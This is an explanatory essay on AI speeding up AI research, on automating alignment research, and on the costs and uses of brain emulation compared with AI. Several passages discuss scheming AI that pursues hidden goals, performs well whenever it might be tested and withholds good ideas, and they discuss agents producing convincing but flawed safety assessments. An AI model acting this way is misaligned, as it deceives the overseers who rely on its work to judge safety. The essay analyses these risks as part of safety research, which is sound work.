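Both statements could be true. If each improvement takes more work than the last, the overall pace of progress might stay the same even if AI does a large share of the work. A company also has reasons to emphasize different things in a safety report and in an interview.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, though AI can't yet design and develop its own successor without people. Progress has sped up much less than code output. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, studied the company for 11 weeks between August and October. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the study found Anthropic is improving its models at roughly twice its previous pace on well-defined tasks, and that METR tentatively attributes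 about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

METR's estimate of the pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) says that a naive extrapolation from this puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

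*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests research skill more directly. In it, AI models and 24 human experts worked on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data or defending a model against hostile prompts. Each model or expert decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. The same AI programmer carried out everyone's experiments on one H100 chip, with a limit of 40 hours of chip time. A model counted as twice as efficient as the best expert if it needed 20 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40.

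Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert on each problem, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that pace continued for the 7 to 20 months that building an emulation would take in Binder's step-by-step estimate, models would become between 5 and 100 times as efficient over that period. The quality of the models' final results has improved more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration.

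Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI model classify 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. None had a major component that was new to the research literature, but none of the experts' submissions did either, so this is weaker evidence against AI than it looks.

The problems in the test were easy to score, and somebody had already chosen them. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported in August that humans still select research goals. In another test, on four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, and the efficiency of two models fell by half or a little more. With so few problems, the drop could be due to chance. If it is real, it matters for safety research, which often has no reliable score.

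Most of these results are about making AI more capable. The plan for automating alignment research (research on making AI do what people intend) is to have AI agents do more of it as they improve. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes one version, in which developers first build agents that can write code, run experiments and design tests, and the developers confirm that these agents aren't scheming (secretly pursuing goals of their own).

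Bowkis and colleagues argue that using AI agents to automate alignment research could go badly wrong even if the agents aren't scheming. Much alignment research consists of fuzzy tasks that people find hard to supervise. The agents could therefore produce a convincing but badly mistaken safety assessment, and developers who believed it could release a dangerous AI.

### Trusting researchers that aren't copies

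The systems in these tests aren't copies of researchers, because their training combines text by millions of people with rewards for good results. They also work differently. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human experts first measured how much results varied between runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check. It also tended to combine several training runs in one experiment, whereas people usually changed one thing at a time.

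These habits make experience with human researchers a poor guide to the models' mistakes, though they don't make the models bad researchers. Joe Carlsmith's 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* distinguishes between judging research by examining the work itself and judging it by the sort of process that produced it. People usually do both. For example, a manager who checks an employee's code may be able to catch honest mistakes but not deliberately hidden ones. That check is good enough if the manager has other reasons to think the employee is honest.

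An accurate copy of the employee would let the manager keep relying on those reasons. Carlsmith imagines training an AI on the work of a top researcher called Bob. If people could trust the AI to act like Bob even on problems where they couldn't check its answers, this would be a fast route to what Carlsmith calls an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that safely does all the thinking in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He thinks it is a very open question whether this would work, given how little data on Bob there is.

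Without an AI Bob, developers need other evidence. They can make the work easier to check by splitting it into parts, or by having AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. They can study how a model's behaviour carries over from work they can check to work they can't. For example, if people can grade easy and medium physics problems but not hard ones, developers can train a model on the easy problems and test it on the medium ones, which gives some indication of how it would do on the hard ones. They can also study the model's internal workings for signs of what it is trying to do.

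A scheming AI could make the behavioural evidence unreliable by acting well whenever it might be under test, and it could hold back good ideas. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that the first AI systems able to do this research won't be schemers. If they are, he would consider using them only temporarily, on work that people can check thoroughly, and he says even this should scare us.

Carlsmith is most optimistic about alignment research that relies on experiments, because science has a good record of judging such work. He is less optimistic about conceptual research, such as deciding whether an overall argument for an AI's safety holds up. Philosophy and political debate are similarly hard to judge, and people rarely settle their disagreements there. He proposes automating the experimental work first and using it to improve people's ability to judge conceptual work. For instance, AI researchers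 could plant subtle errors in philosophical arguments and measure which kinds of AI help let people find them. They could also keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then test whether physicists from other fields can use the model to rediscover them.

This seems the most promising substitute for the trust that copying would have provided, but such experiments can only use known errors, and an assessment of a new superintelligence could fail because of something nobody has thought of. A commenter on the essay argued that capabilities research may be easier to automate than alignment research. Developers can ultimately measure capabilities by something objective, such as revenue, and can try again after a failure, whereas alignment depends on fallible human judgment.

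Carlsmith argues that people should try extremely hard to make automated alignment research work, but he doesn't claim that it will succeed. One alternative he lists is using AI to develop brain emulation quickly, and he supports cautious work on it. Emulated people might have human-like values by default, while an alignment MVP requires at least some success in giving such values to AI. But he expects most versions of the emulation route to need significant limits on AI development, and he thinks it unwise to count on those limits.

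### What an hour of research would cost

Even if emulation arrived in time, it would have to compete with much cheaper labour. The figures for brain emulation and for a senior professional come from Binder. The last row repeats the earlier estimate for a language model, which includes hidden reasoning.

| Who does the work | Cost of one hour's work |
|---|---|
| Brain emulation at human speed | $40,000 |
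| Brain emulation at five times human speed | $8,000 |
| Senior professional | $200 |
| Language model or learned imitation | About $6 |

By these figures, an emulated person costs 40 to 200 times as much as a living one. The true difference may be larger, because an accurate emulation would presumably have to sleep. If it works eight hours in every 24, each working hour at the higher speed costs $24,000. Its owners could avoid this extra cost by restarting it each morning from the same rested state, but then it would forget the previous day. On the other hand, the comparison assumes that one senior professional is as good as another, which is false if only Maria can do the work, because an employer can't hire a second Maria at any salary.

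Binder compares emulated people with AI on the task of writing a 2,000-word memo. At $10 to $30 per million tokens, a language model writes one for 3 to 9 cents. An emulated person who needs three hours costs $24,000, even at five times human speed. This comparison favors the model, because its price covers only the finished text, while the three hours include reading and thinking. Even if the model used a hundred times as many tokens to think and redraft, the memo would cost only $3 to $9.

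Jaffe and Sherburn provide a better comparison, because people and AI worked on the same research problems. An average attempt cost $282 with Claude Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert paid $119 an hour. If nearly all of the $9,123 was pay, the expert worked for about 75 hours. At $8,000 an hour, an emulated expert would cost $600,000 for the same time, more than 2,000 times as much as the AI. The comparison is still biased towards AI, because the problems were easy to score and nobody had to pay extra to check whether the answers were trustworthy.

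Binder also estimates that the 20,000 H100s behind one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. At its top speed, the emulation can do the work of five people, so that is 250 to 500 copies for each person's worth of work. If future models need 100 chips each, the number falls to 40. But copies of a model can't simply be counted as separate people, because they share the same blind spots.

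Cheaper chips would make emulation more competitive with human labour but not with AI, which runs on the same chips. The supply of chips also limits how many emulations could run. Binder uses a forecast of 40 million H100s' worth of AI computing power worldwide by the end of 2026. One percent of that would run 20 emulations. If they ran at five times human speed and didn't need sleep, they could do the work of 100 people.

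These costs don't apply to learned imitation, and builders might avoid some of them by training a small network to copy a brain emulation. Binder cites Joe Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that $10^{15}$ operations a second may be enough for everything the brain does. About 15 H100s can do that for $30 an hour. But the estimate is for performing the brain's tasks, not for matching how one person performs them. Binder guesses that a small network could learn the emulation's next few seconds of behaviour fairly cheaply, but is much less confident about months or years.

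### If governments pause AI

Binder thinks the best case for brain emulation is a world where governments recognise the danger and agree to stop further AI development. Emulated people could then do research without competing against ever better AI. Developers would need to finish the emulations before the agreement collapsed, so starting earlier might help.

Suppose the pause has the same chance $h$ of collapsing in each month, and that building an emulation takes $T$ months. The chance that the pause lasts long enough is $e^{-hT}$. If earlier work shortens the project by $\Delta$ months, that chance rises by about

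$$h\,\Delta\,e^{-hT}$$

A very stable pause would have lasted long enough anyway, and a very fragile one will probably collapse too soon in either case. The gain is largest in between, at $h = 1/T$, when the average length of a pause equals the building time. It is then

$$\frac{\Delta}{eT} = \frac{0.3}{2.718 \times 12} \approx 0.009$$

for a 12-month project finished 0.3 months early, or about 0.9 percentage points.

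| Average length of a pause | Chance it lasts 12 months | Gain from finishing 0.3 months sooner |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2% | 0.2 points |
| 12 months | 37% | 0.9 points |
| 5 years | 82% | 0.4 points |

Binder thinks $100 million spent before AGI might save 0.3 months. If AGI is five years away, for example, he expects all emulation work before then to save one month, and $100 million would pay for about 30 percent of that work.

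He then lowers the gain to 0.3 points, because the pause is unlikely to have the ideal length. He puts the chance that governments agree on a pause *and* emulations turn out to be useful at 1 percent. If both happen, he assumes that having emulations before the pause collapses lowers the risk of existential catastrophe (human extinction or something about as bad) by 10 percentage points. The $100 million therefore reduces the risk by

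$$0.003 \times 0.01 \times 0.1 = 3 \times 10^{-6}$$

or three in a million. Binder calls the calculation deliberately very stylised, and the 1 percent is mostly a guess. Clark reports a statement from employees of several leading AI companies that gives some reason to raise it. They ask the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, and the signatories include Anthropic's chief executive. They are asking for the means to slow down, though, which is less than asking for a pause.

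The numbers would be different for a pause that began before advanced AI existed. Schons expects the first human brain emulation in about 22 years. If a large investment now shortened that by two years, and pauses lasted 22 years on average, the chance that the pause would last until emulation arrived would rise by about 3.5 percentage points. But governments would have to maintain the agreement for two decades.

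The 12-month project also conflicts with the purpose of the pause, because the project assumes that very capable AI already exists and does the research. Governments would have to stop AI development when AI can work out how to build an emulation but isn't yet too dangerous to use. The plan would then depend on an untrusted AI, which is the problem Yudkowsky raised. Each emulation also needs tens of thousands of the chips that a pause would probably restrict, so inspectors would have to make sure that nobody was using them to train AI.

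Emulated people might not add much even if all this worked. A long pause also gives living researchers more time, at a small fraction of the cost. The emulations would need to offer something that more time and salaries for living researchers couldn't provide, such as many copies of one exceptional scientist or a scientist made smarter than any living person. Binder is sceptical about improving emulated people, because chemical changes to the brain already alter personality and making someone much smarter is a far larger change.

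Some supporters hope that a society with emulated people would cope better when AI development resumed. Companies could quickly consult trusted emulated people at every step, there would be less demand for AI, and governments would have experience of policing large computers. Consulting them at every step depends on emulations becoming much cheaper. But demand for emulated people could lead companies to build far more chips, which would be available for AI as soon as the pause ended.

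### Uses after the transition

Emulation may be more useful once the immediate danger has passed, when a late arrival matters less. One proposal is to use an emulated person as a reference for human values. For example, researchers could study how the emulation weighs keeping a promise against a friend's welfare, and check whether an AI weighs them the same way.

Binder doubts that this is necessary as advanced AI arrives. Language models already contain a detailed picture of human values, drawn from what people have written, and researchers can question living people without destroying their brains. One person's values may also be unrepresentative, so researchers might need to scan many people.

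But an emulation would allow experiments that are impossible with a living person. Suppose researchers want to know whether Maria's view on a moral question depends on the order she hears the arguments in. Maria can't forget the first discussion and start again, but researchers could run two copies of her emulation from the same moment and change only the order. If the copies reached different conclusions, an AI that simply adopted one conclusion would be treating an accident of ordering as one of Maria's values.

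Some philosophers also hope for a "long reflection", a period in which humanity thinks carefully about what it values before making irreversible decisions. Emulated people could take part. At five times human speed, ten years of thought would take two years and cost about $700 million per person at Binder's prices. Spending that much would make little sense during a race to build AI, but it could be affordable in a richer and safer world.

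An emulation is also hardest to trust when it thinks for ten years, because long reflection is, as Binder points out, the hardest behaviour to emulate, speed up and validate. If the emulated Maria changed her mind after eight years, researchers would have to work out whether she had been persuaded or whether a small error in her update rules had gradually made her a different person. They would also need an ethical case for running her, because an accurate emulation might be conscious, and its owners could copy it or make it suffer.
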